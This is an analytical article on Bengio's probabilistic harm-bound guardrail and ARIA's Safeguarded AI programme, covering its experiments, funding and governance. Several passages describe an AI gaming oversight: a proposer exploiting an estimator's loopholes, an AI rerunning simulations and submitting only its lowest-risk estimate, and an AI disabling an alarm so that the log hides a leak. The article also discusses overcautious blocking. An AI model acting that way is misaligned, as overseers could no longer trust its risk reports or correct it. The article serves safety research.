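This looks much less practical with a realistic number of theories. Nobody knows which theory is true or what its starting weight is, so a developer has to choose α based on the lowest-weighted theory they want to be safe against. If each bit of length halves the starting weight, as Bengio had suggested, a theory 100 bits long (about twelve characters of ordinary text) would start with a weight of roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹. To cover it at 95%, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³². An α that small could let an enormous number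 of strange theories onto the shortlist, and one alarming theory is enough to block an action.

### The exploding slot machine

The experiment uses a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, which the AI can see, and a hidden list determines which features pay. A lever's average payout is the number of paying features it has, and each pull adds random noise. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each counts as a theory. The AI starts by giving them all the same weight, calculates the exact updated weights after every pull, and favours levers with higher expected payouts.

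If a payout goes above a certain level, the machine explodes and the round ends. The levers that attract the AI most are therefore the most dangerous. Bengio's group meant this to imitate a situation in which the user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. A round lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the rule blocks every lever. The group ran 10,000 rounds and tried several limits on the risk. They compared four rules, only one of which had access to the true theory.

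| Rule | The risk it compares with the limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The risk under the true theory | Almost no explosions at strict limits, but many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Average | The weighted average over all theories | No explosions at strict limits, frequent ones at looser limits, and generally less reward than cheating |
| Largest product | The risk under the theory with the largest product | Few explosions and little reward |
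| Shortlist | The highest risk on the shortlist | Frequent explosions with α near 1; few explosions and little reward with α near 0; results similar to the average in between |

Bengio and colleagues plot the explosions and rewards but state hardly any of the values in the text, so it is easier to rank the rules than to tell how much reward is lost through caution. They calculate that if every pull carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls would be about 93%, which is why even the cheating rule did badly at a limit of 0.1. To keep the total risk over 25 pulls below 5%, the limit for each pull would have to be about 0.2%, and an AI that acts thousands of times a day would need a far stricter limit.

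The experiment doesn't show that the cautious rules are better than averaging. With α in the middle of its range, the shortlist sometimes earned less and caused more explosions than the average, and sometimes earned more and caused fewer. The game suits averaging perfectly because the program draws the hidden list at random from the same 1,024 possibilities to which the AI initially gives equal weight, and the AI updates those weights without error. If the average for a lever is 5%, such levers explode 5% of the time over many rounds. The experiment did not test the case for caution, which is that real starting weights will be wrong.

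Each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001. It probably didn't cover the settings that let the AI earn a reasonable reward, which were likely above that.

In a separate test with no blocking, Bengio's group measured how often the shortlist's figure was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem requires, but the high rate came from the safer levers, where an underestimate would have mattered less. For levers with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave too low a figure.

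The game changed between versions. In August 2024, the machine exploded when a payout exceeded the average payout of that round's best lever, so the best lever always had a 50% risk. The June 2025 revision used one fixed threshold for all rounds, equal to what the best lever pays on average across rounds. In the original game, the average rule exploded only "slightly more often" than the cheating rule at looser limits, but in the revised game it did so "frequently". How bad averaging looks therefore depends quite a lot on the details of a toy problem.

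### If the true theory is missing

Both theorems need the true theory to be among the candidates. The paper gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise, in which a coin is fair but the AI considers only two theories, that the coin favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The AI keeps swinging from near certainty in one theory to near certainty in the other, however many tosses it sees.

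Bengio's answer in February was to let theories be computer programs of any length, which can express anything computable. The set would then include the correct theory or, he added, at least the best one that a human could conceive by combining existing ideas. That qualification is a major concession, because the proofs are about the theory that actually generates the data, which may differ from the best theory people can think of.

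For independent data, the June 2025 revision partly addresses the case where the true theory is missing. The candidates closest to the true theory then together gain nearly all the weight. The same argument applies to what those candidates predict about harm, but they could be wrong about the one action that matters. Bengio and colleagues also hope that future work on partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong, could remove the need for a single model that gets everything right.

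*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, calls the paper's main results "genuine" and praises its honesty about assumptions. The assumption that the theories can be numbered seems less troubling than the assumption that the true theory is among them. Theories with a continuously adjustable quantity, such as the exact strength of a chemical reaction, can't be numbered, but computer programs, which are Bengio's own choice of theories, always can be.

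### If the estimates are wrong

The theorems also assume exact posteriors, which a neural network could only approximate. In February, Bengio sorted the possible errors by how dangerous they are. If the network gives weight to a bad theory, the AI may be too cautious, but it can still use the right theory to detect danger. If the network has the right theories with slightly wrong weights, its developers can measure the error in training and allow for it. The serious danger is that the network misses a theory. Besides having the AI read the scientific literature, he proposed deliberately sampling unusual theories during training. The AI could also keep sampling when it faces a difficult decision, as the Go program AlphaGo searches ahead before it moves.

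One of Bengio's co-authors introduced the paper to AI safety researchers in *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent* and expected them to object that getting the oracle is the hard part. The co-author agreed ("yes, I think so") and thought Bengio probably would too. Getting trustworthy estimates of harm might require solving "eliciting latent knowledge", the unsolved problem of getting an AI to report what it knows rather than what people want to hear. The co-author described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" and contrasted it with more "hardcore" plans for formal verification. On the joint paper's scale, this puts the method below the verification levels Dalrymple was aiming for.

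Bengio was more hopeful in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a post of 29 August 2024. He pointed out that the network's estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power and no extra data. More power could therefore make the system safer, whereas most catastrophic scenarios get worse as AI grows more powerful. This advantage fits the shortlist theorem, which holds however little data there is. It fits the theorem for independent data less well, because that theorem needs enough observations for the true theory to become the most probable. More computing power also cannot add a theory that is missing from the candidates.

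More power could also help the AI proposing the actions find loopholes in the estimator, and the paper leaves open how to make sure it has not learned to do so. Bengio's February design offers some protection, because the same network would both suggest actions and judge them. If the network fails to recognize a harm, it can't deliberately exploit that error, although it could still suggest the harmful action by accident. A separately trained agent could exploit such errors deliberately.

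The search for the cautious theory must be repeated each time the AI is about to act. The authors admit that finding the shortlist is much harder than estimating the posterior. Bengio had credited Dalrymple with an alternative, which was to prove that no dangerous theory exists. Such a proof could divide the theories into groups and show, group by group, that none exceeds the limit. The August paper instead suggests training a network to sample likely candidates, which is much easier but could miss a dangerous theory.

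### Who decides what counts as harm?

The mathematics requires only that harm be a yes-or-no event, and Bengio's group leaves others to define what counts as harm. The 2024 version put off specifying harm. The 2025 revision says that developers need not write down a safety rule if they build a process that produces information about harm, but it puts off designing that process too. Bengio had already proposed that the AI weigh every plausible meaning of harm. People might first state in ordinary language the kind of harm they care about, perhaps through a democratic process or a document like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

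Even when harm is clearly defined, an AI that can interfere with the records can learn the wrong definition. Suppose that harm at the chemical plant means a gas leak, and that the AI learns about leaks from an alarm log. Under one theory, harm is a leak. Under another, harm is an entry in the log. While the alarm works, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. If the AI then disables the alarm and gas escapes, the log doesn't record the leak. The evidence now favours the second theory, and the AI wrongly learns that harm is only a log entry.

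If α is small enough, both theories will very probably stay on the shortlist until the alarm first fails. If tampering with the alarm also counts as harm under the theory about real leaks, the rule can block the first attempt. It has to block that one, because after a successful attempt the evidence begins to count against the right theory.

### Useful actions that the rule blocks

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first of their open problems. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that harmless actions will cause harm. For example, a theory might match the true one except for predicting that turning on a particular lamp next Tuesday will kill someone, and no evidence gathered before Tuesday could count against it.

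The largest-product rule can also rate a safer action as riskier. Suppose the stable theory of the tank now has a weight of 0.999 and the impurity theory 0.001. Heating the tank has a risk of 5% under the stable theory and 90% under the impurity theory. The stable theory has the larger product, so the rule returns 5% and allows the AI to heat the tank. Stirring the tank has a risk of 0.01% under the stable theory and 90% under the impurity theory. The impurity theory now has the larger product, so the rule returns 90% and blocks stirring. Averaged over both theories by weight, stirring is about fifty times safer than heating. The shortlist rule avoids this problem because it uses the same theories for both actions.

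The paper suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, an idea from earlier work by Cohen and Marcus Hutter. That could work well for a plant with experienced operators. It helps less with actions that no human has taken, where a very capable AI would be most useful and its mistakes would be hardest to foresee.

### Later work and funding

In *GSAI Seminar November 2024*, Lummis (2024) invited researchers interested in guaranteed safe AI to a talk by Bengio on these bounds. One question in the talk was whether an oracle trained only to estimate probabilities could be turned into an agent by sampling actions from it. Bengio and colleagues published the paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025.

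The theorems in the 2024 paper assumed that the estimator could be trusted and had no aims of its own. In June 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues addressed that assumption in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They warn that training an AI on the results its outputs bring about can give it goals nobody specified. Their formal argument concerns a predictor trained instead to approximate the posterior.

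Neither the August 2024 version of the harm-bound paper nor the June 2025 revision has an acknowledgements section or mentions ARIA. Bengio wrote in February 2024 that he had received funding for this line of research, but did not name the funder. ARIA appointed him in the same month that the first version came out, so his group must have done most of the work before he took the post. In the revision, four of the seven authors, including Bengio, listed LawZero among their affiliations.

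## How did Safeguarded AI divide the work, and where did learned probabilities fit?

Safeguarded AI divided its work into three areas. Researchers in the tooling area wrote languages and software for describing the world and checking proofs. Those in machine learning were to train AI systems to use these tools, and those in applications were to test the result in real industries. Learned probabilities of the kind Bengio proposed could have been used at each stage of the machine-learning work, and formal proof was the other way to decide whether an action was safe. This division applied within ARIA's programme, and no published document assigned any of the work to Bengio's group.

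### What each area was to build

Dalrymple gave each area a common doubt to disprove. He thought the programme would be valuable if even one of the three succeeded.

| Area | Doubt to disprove | What would disprove it | Planned funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can state formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. | Experts who aren't mathematicians write models and safety limits for their own fields. | £3.5m for theory, £14.2m for software and interfaces |
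| Machine learning | Even if they could, an AI trained to meet such limits could not compete with ordinary AI. | In a simulation, a certified controller outperforms uncertified ones and copes better when things go wrong. | £1m for up to five teams to write plans, then £18m for one organisation |
| Applications | Even if such an AI existed, nobody would use it. | An organisation uses one in its real operations. | £5.4m for about ten pilots, then about £8m for two to four teams |

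The theory teams in the tooling area had the most abstract job. Dalrymple asked for a general language in which experts could list everything in their own fields that might matter for safety, because a list for the whole world would never end. Models from different fields also had to fit together, since a lockdown, for example, changes both the course of an epidemic and when people use electricity. Dalrymple's programme funded 22 theory projects and expected them to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation.

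The language had to distinguish uncertainty that a forecaster can put a probability on, such as tomorrow's wind, from uncertainty for which nobody has a sound probability, such as what a hostile electricity trader will do. In the trader's case, a model may list the trader's options, and the guarantee must then hold for all of them.

Other tooling teams would turn the language into software. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, between three and six teams would share the £14.2m, with a decision after 12 months on whether each project should continue. Some would build the software that stores models and checks certificates, and others would build the interface experts would use to work with it. Social scientists would develop ways for the people affected to decide together how much risk to accept. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, reported that 50 software engineers and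 category theorists, who study how mathematical structures fit together, were meeting in Bristol that August with the aim of using mathematics to contain powerful AI.

ARIA brought in the applications teams before the other areas had any tools to give them, so that real needs would shape the tools. The call that Dalrymple's team published in August 2024 required these teams to write their first models by hand or find existing ones, starting with an easy version of their problem and working up to harder ones. Their specifications would serve as tests for the whole programme. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) mentioned two of the pilots, one involving AstraZeneca on the manufacture of biological medicines and one at Lindus Health on the design of clinical trials.

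ARIA left verified software out of the August 2024 call because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. It would have suited a simplified gatekeeper very well. Two years later, ARIA was spending its applications funding on cybersecurity.

### The four machine-learning objectives

Researchers in the machine-learning area were to start with a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI systems, and train copies of it for different jobs. In the August 2024 version of the thesis, which allowed a wider range of methods than the February version, Dalrymple listed four objectives and placed three of them on the scales from the joint paper.

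The first was world modelling, at levels W2 to W4. AI assistants would translate what experts said and wrote into the formal language, and translate it back so the experts could check it. They would also collect numbers from spreadsheets, design drawings and charts, and suggest models of their own.

Learned probabilities could enter as soon as measurements arrived, because the assistants had to use the data to revise the models. Dalrymple suggested that the assistants could learn to approximate posteriors, and cited an article by Bengio's group on generative flow networks. These are neural networks that learn to produce theories in proportion to their probability, so a theory with a posterior of 20% comes up about one time in five. A world model made this way would start at W2.

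The second objective was coherent reasoning, at verification level V6. An ordinary chatbot might put the chance of a storm at 30%, the chance that a storm, if one comes, brings down a power line at 10%, and the chance of both at 8%. The first two figures imply 3% for both, so the answers are contradictory and nobody could base a safety limit on them.

Dalrymple named two ways to get coherent answers. One was amortised inference, which is central to Bengio's method. The other was to use a neural network to guide an exact algorithm, because good guesses about where to look can make a very slow search fast enough to use. A bad guess slows the search but doesn't make the answer wrong, since the algorithm still checks what it finds. Amortised inference has no such check, so the accuracy of its answers depends on its training.

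A V6 estimate is certain to be right only in the limit. Dalrymple wanted more than that before an AI could act, so the third objective, safety verification, started at V7. He described three ways to meet it:

- **V7:** The system combines a V6 estimator with a search for the worst case among the uncertainties that have no probability. A V6 program might sample a million ordinary days on the grid before it reached the one on which a trader exploits a pricing rule. A V7 program looks for that day deliberately.
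- **V8:** The system uses amortised inference with a known limit on its error after a finite amount of computing.
- **V9:** The system computes an upper limit on the risk that is certain to hold in the world model, and supplies a proof certificate.

Bengio's search for a plausible theory that predicts harm resembles the V7 search, except that his theories have weights, unlike the trader's options. Dalrymple also cited work by Joseph Halpern, a co-author of the 2024 paper, on weighting the possibilities before looking for the worst one. Weighting them would make the two searches more similar.

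Bengio's approach could contribute most at V8, though that was also where it had the most left to prove. His group's bounds assume exact posteriors, so reaching V8 would require bounding the neural network's error.

Dalrymple was not sure that AI could find V9 proofs for real systems, so he also planned to explore certificates showing that a risk estimate had been computed correctly. Suppose a program estimates the risk of a blackout under an AI's plan by simulating 100,000 random days. The AI could make its plan look safer by repeating the simulation with different random numbers and submitting only the run with the lowest estimate. To prevent this, the random numbers would come from a public source that nobody can control, and a checker would confirm that the AI used them and carried out each step correctly. The result would still be an estimate, but outsiders could audit it, which they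 could not do with an estimate from Bengio's sampling method.

Dalrymple's team published a call for a machine-learning organisation in April 2025. The two main options for applicants were proof certificates and amortised inference whose estimates become correct as computing increases. The goal was to reject any action whose chance of breaking the specification was above a threshold, the same kind of rule that Bengio had posted in February 2024. The thesis had also asked for a learned estimator to come with either a search for the worst case or a known limit on its error. The call's shorter description omits this condition but refers applicants to the thesis for details.

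The fourth objective was policy training, which Dalrymple did not assign a level. A policy is the rule a controller uses to choose its actions. He wanted one policy that performs very well in ordinary conditions and a backup policy that performs less well but stays within the specification in many more situations. The verifier could help train them by ruling out unsafe actions before the controller tried them in simulation. Each failure it found could also become a new training example.

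The guarantees would cover a limited period, such as the next day, and a formula in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests why. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the chance that it stays right for n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts every five minutes, with ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.97% over a day but about 90% over a year.

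### An illustration: a battery on the power grid

The following illustration uses invented numbers and applies the workflow in the thesis to a job that Dalrymple suggested in his 2025 article, deciding when to charge and discharge the batteries on a power grid. His own example specifications were that the voltage must never fall below a set level and that the grid must always have a set number of minutes of backup power.

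A town gets its electricity through a single line and has a large battery nearby. The battery's owner makes money by selling stored power when prices are high. If the line fails, the battery has to supply the town with 20 megawatt-hours over the half hour it takes a gas plant to start.

| Step | Who or what does it | Could a Scientist AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the world model | Grid engineers with AI assistants, in the tooling area's language | In part. It could propose theories and give each a probability, and the engineers would audit them. |
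| Set the specification: the chance that a sale leaves the town without power must be below 1 in 10,000 | The people affected, with engineers to put their decision into the formal language | No, though it could estimate the consequences of different limits. |
| Propose a sale | The trained controller | No. The controller pursues a goal, and a Scientist AI is designed not to. |
| Work out the risk of the sale | The verifier | Yes, if the verifier uses learned probabilities. The alternative is an AI that searches for a proof. |
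| Check the certificate, if there is one | A small, trusted program | No. |
| Watch for signs that the world model is wrong | Monitoring software | Yes. It could report that another theory now fits the data better. |
| Take over if a check fails | The backup policy | No. |

Suppose the battery holds 40 megawatt-hours and the controller proposes to sell 25. The remaining 15 would not supply the town for half an hour, and the battery needs an hour to recharge. If the line fails during that hour, the town loses power. In the engineers' model, the chance of this is 1 in 50,000. The AI finds a proof that the risk is below the limit, the trusted program accepts the certificate, and the sale goes ahead.

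A Scientist AI that had read the maintenance reports might give a weight of 5% to the theory that a switch on the line is wearing out, which would raise the chance of a failure to 1 in 100. The average risk over both theories is then about 1 in 1,900, and Bengio's cautious rule gives 1 in 100. Both figures are above the limit, so the sale would not go ahead. The proof was valid, but only for a model without a worn switch. If the engineers added the switch to the model, the AI could no longer find a proof.

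A Scientist AI could probably have helped the gatekeeper most by showing the engineers what their model left out, at least when somebody had written about it.

If a check fails before the controller goes into service, the tooling area's software returns an example of what went wrong, such as a cold evening on which the line fails just after a sale, and the controller trains on it. Once the controller is in service, the verifier checks each action before it happens, as with the dam's two controllers. If the backup policy might not be able to recover after the action, or if the verifier runs out of time, the backup policy takes over and recharges the battery.

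Dalrymple noted that an engineer can prove such a system safe by induction, because each time the backup policy takes over, the check on the previous action has already shown that this policy can recover.

The time limit affects the choice between proofs and learned probabilities. A trained network can give an estimate almost at once, while a search for a new proof might take hours. A slow verifier would not endanger the town, but the backup policy would control the battery so often that it would earn very little.

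The battery might also lose charge faster than the engineers' model allows. The monitoring that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes could detect this, but switching to a backup only works if the backup doesn't rely on the same mistaken model. The 2024 paper addresses this in its example of a self-driving car, where the backup system uses a world model with weaker assumptions and has fewer rules to satisfy.

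### The planned hand-overs

ARIA's two calls for the machine-learning organisation, in April and June 2025, included the same schedule for passing work between the areas:

- Early 2026: The machine-learning organisation starts work.
- May 2026: It approves the requirements for the tooling area's software and interfaces.
- July 2026: ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four fields.
- September 2026: The theory teams hand over the full definition of the language, so that the software teams can build it.
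- August or September 2027: The software teams finish, and the machine-learning organisation takes over the maintenance of their code.
- End of 2027: The applications teams deliver products that are ready to use, or real pilots.

This schedule looks very tight. The applications teams would have had only three or four months with the finished software before their own deadline, and the machine-learning organisation would have spent most of its two years training AI systems to use a language whose software was still being built. Early prototypes would have helped. In his thesis, Dalrymple wrote that he was still trying to work out how each team could start with a preliminary version of what it needed.

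In return, the applications teams were supposed to measure how well the trained systems performed in their fields, and the social scientists were supposed to look for weaknesses in how the machine-learning organisation decided what to release.

Almost every hand-over involved the machine-learning organisation. It had to approve the software's requirements, train the AI systems that the applications teams were waiting for, and maintain the finished code. ARIA had not yet chosen this organisation and warned in the April call that it might fund nobody. When ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area that November, the tooling teams lost the organisation that was meant to take over their code.

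### Open tools and secret machine learning

Dalrymple wanted the tooling area to produce open-source code and freely available papers. He hoped that countries and companies would eventually use the same tools to check one another's AI systems, and private patents would hinder that. He suggested that organisations that distrust each other could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing the information behind it.

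Staff in the machine-learning area were to sign strict confidentiality agreements and keep secret both the trained models and most of their concrete ideas about algorithms. This was to prevent misuse, since a method that makes an AI reliably meet any specification also works for a harmful one. By 2025, ARIA had stopped prescribing how the organisation should handle intellectual property and asked applicants to propose a plan, but it still required a secure environment. The applications teams could keep ownership of what they made, as long as researchers in the other two areas could use their data for non-commercial research.

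Secrecy is less of a problem for proofs than for learned estimates, because anyone with the open tools could check a certificate from a secret AI. An estimate from a secret neural network is much harder to check, because outsiders would want to know how the organisation trained it and which theories it might have missed. Bengio's group had published the mathematics of its bounds, but a network built on them within ARIA's programme would have been part of the secret work.

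### ARIA and Bengio's own group

ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* named Bengio and Dalrymple as people who would support the new organisation. ARIA also said it would encourage the organisation to form partnerships abroad, particularly to share information that mattered for safety, but it did not name any partners. Bengio's research group in Montreal would have been an obvious candidate, but ARIA gave the group no task, budget or deadline.

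Dalrymple's team published the second call three weeks after LawZero launched and made no provision for the nonprofit. The machine-learning organisation had to be based in the UK, so LawZero could not have run it from Montreal.

The four objectives would have made it fairly easy to write down a division of labour. Bengio's group could have built the probability estimator for the second and third objectives, while ARIA's teams supplied the modelling language, the certificates and the controllers. Both sides had described how the two plans could complement each other, but no published agreement committed either side to act on this.

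## What did Bengio do as Scientific Director, and did ARIA's plan change?

Bengio advised the Safeguarded AI programme but did not control its budget. In 2025, he and Dalrymple offered to meet the teams that hoped to run its machine-learning work. ARIA's plan changed around the time Bengio joined, in a way that suited his methods. Dalrymple added an objective for estimating probabilities and no longer insisted that every risk figure be a proven upper limit. Bengio probably influenced these changes, though more likely as Dalrymple's co-author than as Scientific Director, and ARIA's documents don't show who proposed them.

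### An adviser with no budget

ARIA announced Bengio's appointment on 7 August 2024. He would give scientific and strategic advice to Dalrymple's team and the researchers it funded. His advice would cover the whole programme but focus on the applications and machine-learning areas, which were both at an early stage. Applicants were still writing proposals for the first applications grants, and the machine-learning area had nobody to run it.

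ARIA's newsletter described Bengio, the Scientific Director, as "supporting the work led by" Dalrymple, the Programme Director. By May 2024, three months before Bengio's appointment, ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards* already credited Dalrymple with designing and overseeing the programme, with feedback from other researchers.

The call for proposals that Dalrymple's team published in April 2025 shows the difference between the two jobs most clearly. At ARIA, each Programme Director directs the review, selection and funding of a set of projects. Experts inside and outside the agency advise on the proposals, and the Programme Director has to justify the choices internally before they become final. The call gives the Scientific Director no vote or veto. Bengio may have been one of the expert reviewers, but the call does not name them.

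### Two texts labelled v1.1

Dalrymple published his thesis in February 2024 and then revised it twice. Two different texts have "v1.1" on their first page, which makes the versions easy to confuse.

The real v1.1 came out after the programme's launch in April. In it, Dalrymple moved the applications work forward and warned that he might still change the structure of the machine-learning area. He changed it in v1.2, which, unlike v1.1, cites the joint paper of May 2024. ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024), published in August, lists the same four objectives as v1.2, so he had settled on the new structure by then. The accessible copy of v1.2 is still labelled v1.1, so a reader relying on the label could conclude that nothing had changed.

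| | Earlier text (v1.1) | Later text (v1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the machine-learning area | Four separate subareas | One organisation with four objectives |
| How AI shows that an action is safe | It finds a proof that the risk is below a limit. | It finds such a proof, or makes a learned estimate that meets extra conditions. |
| What AI proposes from data alone | Mathematical models | "(A distribution over) mathematical models" |
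| What counts as a certificate | A proof | A proof, or a record showing that a program carried out a random calculation correctly |
| Checks during operation | A verifier fast enough to run in real time | The same, but the verifier may rely on estimated risks |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Part of the machine-learning area | Work for two to four social-science teams in the tooling area |

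The words "a distribution over" are a small addition that fits Bengio's method closely, because a posterior is a distribution over theories.

In the later text, Dalrymple said he had added an objective for AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities, which he considered "required to capture the full scope of approaches we are interested in exploring". He would also now accept "estimates with merely asymptotic correctness guarantees if they incorporate adversarial training", meaning estimates guaranteed to be correct only in the limit.

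### What the new wording allows

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another, such as the chance of a blackout if a controller sells power now. A verifier needs these probabilities whether it relies on proofs or estimates. The two versions of the thesis differ in how much certainty they require about those probabilities.

Under v1.1, the verifier had to supply a sound bound, which is a figure that is never lower than the true risk in the model, even if the calculation stops early. An asymptotically correct estimate can be too low if the calculation stops early.

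Suppose the limit on the chance of a blackout is 1%, and a program has examined situations that make up 90% of the probability in the model. Blackouts in those situations account for 0.1% of the total probability. A sound method must count every unexamined situation as a possible blackout, so its upper bound is 10.1% and it rejects the action. A program that extrapolates from the examined situations estimates the risk at about 0.11% and accepts the action. If the remaining situations do resemble the examined ones, the sound method has blocked an action that was within the limit. If half of them end in a blackout, the true risk is about 5%, far above the estimate.

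Real proof methods can rule out large groups of situations at once. For a complicated system, the bound may still be too loose to be useful, however much computing is available. That gave Dalrymple, who doubted whether AI could find the proofs he wanted, a good reason to fund a second method.

His condition about adversarial training is not entirely clear, because it appears in the summary of changes at the front of the thesis, but the detailed objective describes the V7 search for the worst case instead. Adversarial training uses hard cases to improve a network's estimates in general, while a search looks for what could go wrong with the particular action under consideration. The search seems the stronger protection, particularly for unusual actions that did not come up in training.

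Dalrymple still wanted proofs. In both versions he wrote that he would prefer a guarantee covering every plausible set of starting conditions, and in both the gatekeeper checks proof certificates. In the later version he therefore asks for a proof in the general argument but accepts something weaker in the plan for the machine-learning area. Accepting both is reasonable for a research programme that doesn't yet know what will work, but less so for somebody deciding whether to connect an AI system to the grid, who would need to know which kind of evidence they were getting.

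A smaller edit points the same way. The earlier text promised safety measures that would channel AI's potential "not only responsibly, but legibly and verifiably so", while the later text promises only "responsibly". This edit may not mean much, because the later text still requires people to audit the world models.

### Rivals who have to trust each other

Accepting weaker guarantees might also have damaged Dalrymple's larger plan. He hoped that rival countries or companies would agree to use very powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, at least until the world was safe from rogue AI. He thought such an agreement could work if it needed to last less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would.

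An appendix models the agreement as a game between two players, each of whom chooses either guaranteed AI or mainstream AI. In v1.1, Dalrymple assumed that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophic accident and guaranteed AI a 0.6% chance. Guaranteed AI earns about 17% as much for ten years, and a player who chooses it has only a 5% chance of winning a race against a mainstream rival. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1. On average, a player can expect the following:

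| The player's choice | If the rival chooses guaranteed AI | If the rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best to make the same choice it expects from its rival, either choosing guaranteed AI or joining the race to build mainstream AI. Both would prefer that they both choose guaranteed AI, but each has to trust the other to do so.

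A learned estimate would probably let through more accidents than a proof, so the 0.6% would rise. On Dalrymple's other assumptions, a player would do better to keep cooperating with a cooperative rival until that figure reached about 24%. In this model, then, the agreement would easily hold if good estimates replaced proofs.

This mostly reflects how little the model includes. Nobody who wanted guaranteed safe AI would accept a 24% chance of disaster, and the model assumes the players comply once they have chosen. In practice, each would want to check what the other was doing, which is harder with estimates than with proof certificates, so the new wording may have weakened the plan more than these figures suggest.

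### How much of the change came from Bengio?

The best evidence for Bengio's influence is how well the new text fits his work. Amortised inference, which is central to his method, appears under both coherent reasoning and safety verification. In August 2024, his group released a paper on bounding harm that estimates the same kind of conditional probability. ARIA also asked him to concentrate on the area whose objectives had changed.

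ARIA announced Bengio's post on 7 August, and the call for interest from the same month already lists the new objectives. Unless he had started work well before the announcement, he had very little time to change the plan as Scientific Director.

Bengio could easily have influenced the plan earlier, because he had been working with Dalrymple since at least February. Their joint paper in May put learned estimates on the same scale as proofs, and Dalrymple used that scale to define the new objectives. Dalrymple would also have found it awkward to exclude Bengio's method from his programme after co-writing a paper that accepted it as a form of guaranteed safe AI.

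Other evidence weighs against attributing the plan's changes to Bengio. Dalrymple had already suggested in v1.1 that AI assistants learn approximate posteriors, citing Bengio's group. Version 1.2 also used learned probabilities to judge whether an action was safe.

Bengio isn't prominent in the citations either. The later thesis cites five sources that the earlier one doesn't: the joint paper, two papers on harm and uncertainty that Joseph Halpern co-wrote, and two on the theory of machine learning. Halpern co-wrote three of the five and Bengio one. Dalrymple cited neither Bengio's February post on a Cautious Scientist AI nor the August paper.

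Dalrymple credited public feedback and conversations with experts, whom he didn't name. Bengio was very likely one of them. But the documents don't show whether Bengio, Halpern or another co-author made the case for estimates, or whether Dalrymple reached the idea himself while writing the joint paper.

### The search for one organisation

ARIA planned to give all the machine-learning research to a single organisation. In August 2024 it invited expressions of interest from people who might found one and from existing bodies, such as AI companies, that might set one up as an affiliate. It wanted the organisation to be a nonprofit and expected to open the first funding call before the end of the year.

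The call slipped to April 2025. Meanwhile, ARIA published a new version of its request, which listed the grant as £18m and left out the word "non-profit". If ARIA was considering a commercial company, it had dropped the idea by the time the call opened.

Dalrymple's team divided the search into two phases. In Phase 1, up to five teams would share £1m, and one or two people from each would work full-time for three and a half months on a detailed proposal. In Phase 2, one organisation would receive £18m for work in 2026 and 2027. Teams that had missed Phase 1 could still apply for Phase 2.

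The winner had to be a UK nonprofit with world-class cybersecurity and a diverse board whose only mission was to ensure that the organisation's decisions served humanity. Companies and universities could not run the work directly, because Dalrymple's team didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. They could instead set up an affiliated nonprofit, which might share their brand, staff or money but needed its own board and legal structure. The call gave the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples of what universities might create together.

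Applicants also had to secure pledges of at least £3.6m from other funders, conditional on winning ARIA's award. This was stricter than the August 2024 request, in which ARIA wanted some outside funding before the end of the programme. An established laboratory might have managed this without much trouble, but researchers starting a new organisation had to persuade donors to pledge millions to it before it existed, even though it would probably lose the competition.

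In June, Dalrymple's team opened Phase 2 for proposals. Applicants could write up to 10 pages on five technical questions and up to 40 pages on nine questions about the organisation. They had to explain how they would make nonprofit status as permanent as possible, how staff incentives would match the mission, and how they would stop inventions from passing to a different owner after a restructuring.

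Those questions make sense for a technology that the team thought could be dangerous in the wrong hands. They also greatly narrowed the field of applicants. The ideal applicant was a group with both leading machine-learning researchers and people who knew charity law, fundraising and information security, and it was based in Britain or willing to move there.

One technical question required applicants to predict how their measures of success would improve over two years, taking into account the progress that AI would make without them. The team evidently saw that ordinary AI models might overtake specialised ones. The question looks especially important in hindsight because the speed of that progress was central to ARIA's decision to end the search in November 2025.

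The April call also sets out the most specific task for Bengio in ARIA's documents. Each Phase 1 team could have at least two meetings of about 90 minutes with him and Dalrymple. If five teams had accepted, the meetings would have taken at least 15 hours. Teams that missed the April deadline could send a shorter proposal until 17 August and, if it was good enough, meet the programme's staff and Bengio without receiving Phase 1 money. In the call, ARIA also recommended that applicants see a recorded conversation about the machine-learning area between Bengio, Dalrymple and Ammann, then the programme's Technical Specialist. Adam Marblestone, who was not part of the programme, moderated it.

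These meetings may have given Bengio more practical influence than his title did. Amortised inference was one of the two main technical options in the call, and few people were better placed to tell a team whether its plan for using it would work. His position became more sensitive in June, when he launched LawZero while the teams were still writing their proposals. The call required reviewers to stay out of decisions about applicants with whom they had a real or apparent conflict of interest. That rule would have applied to Bengio if he reviewed proposals, but it did not mention advice given beforehand, such as his.

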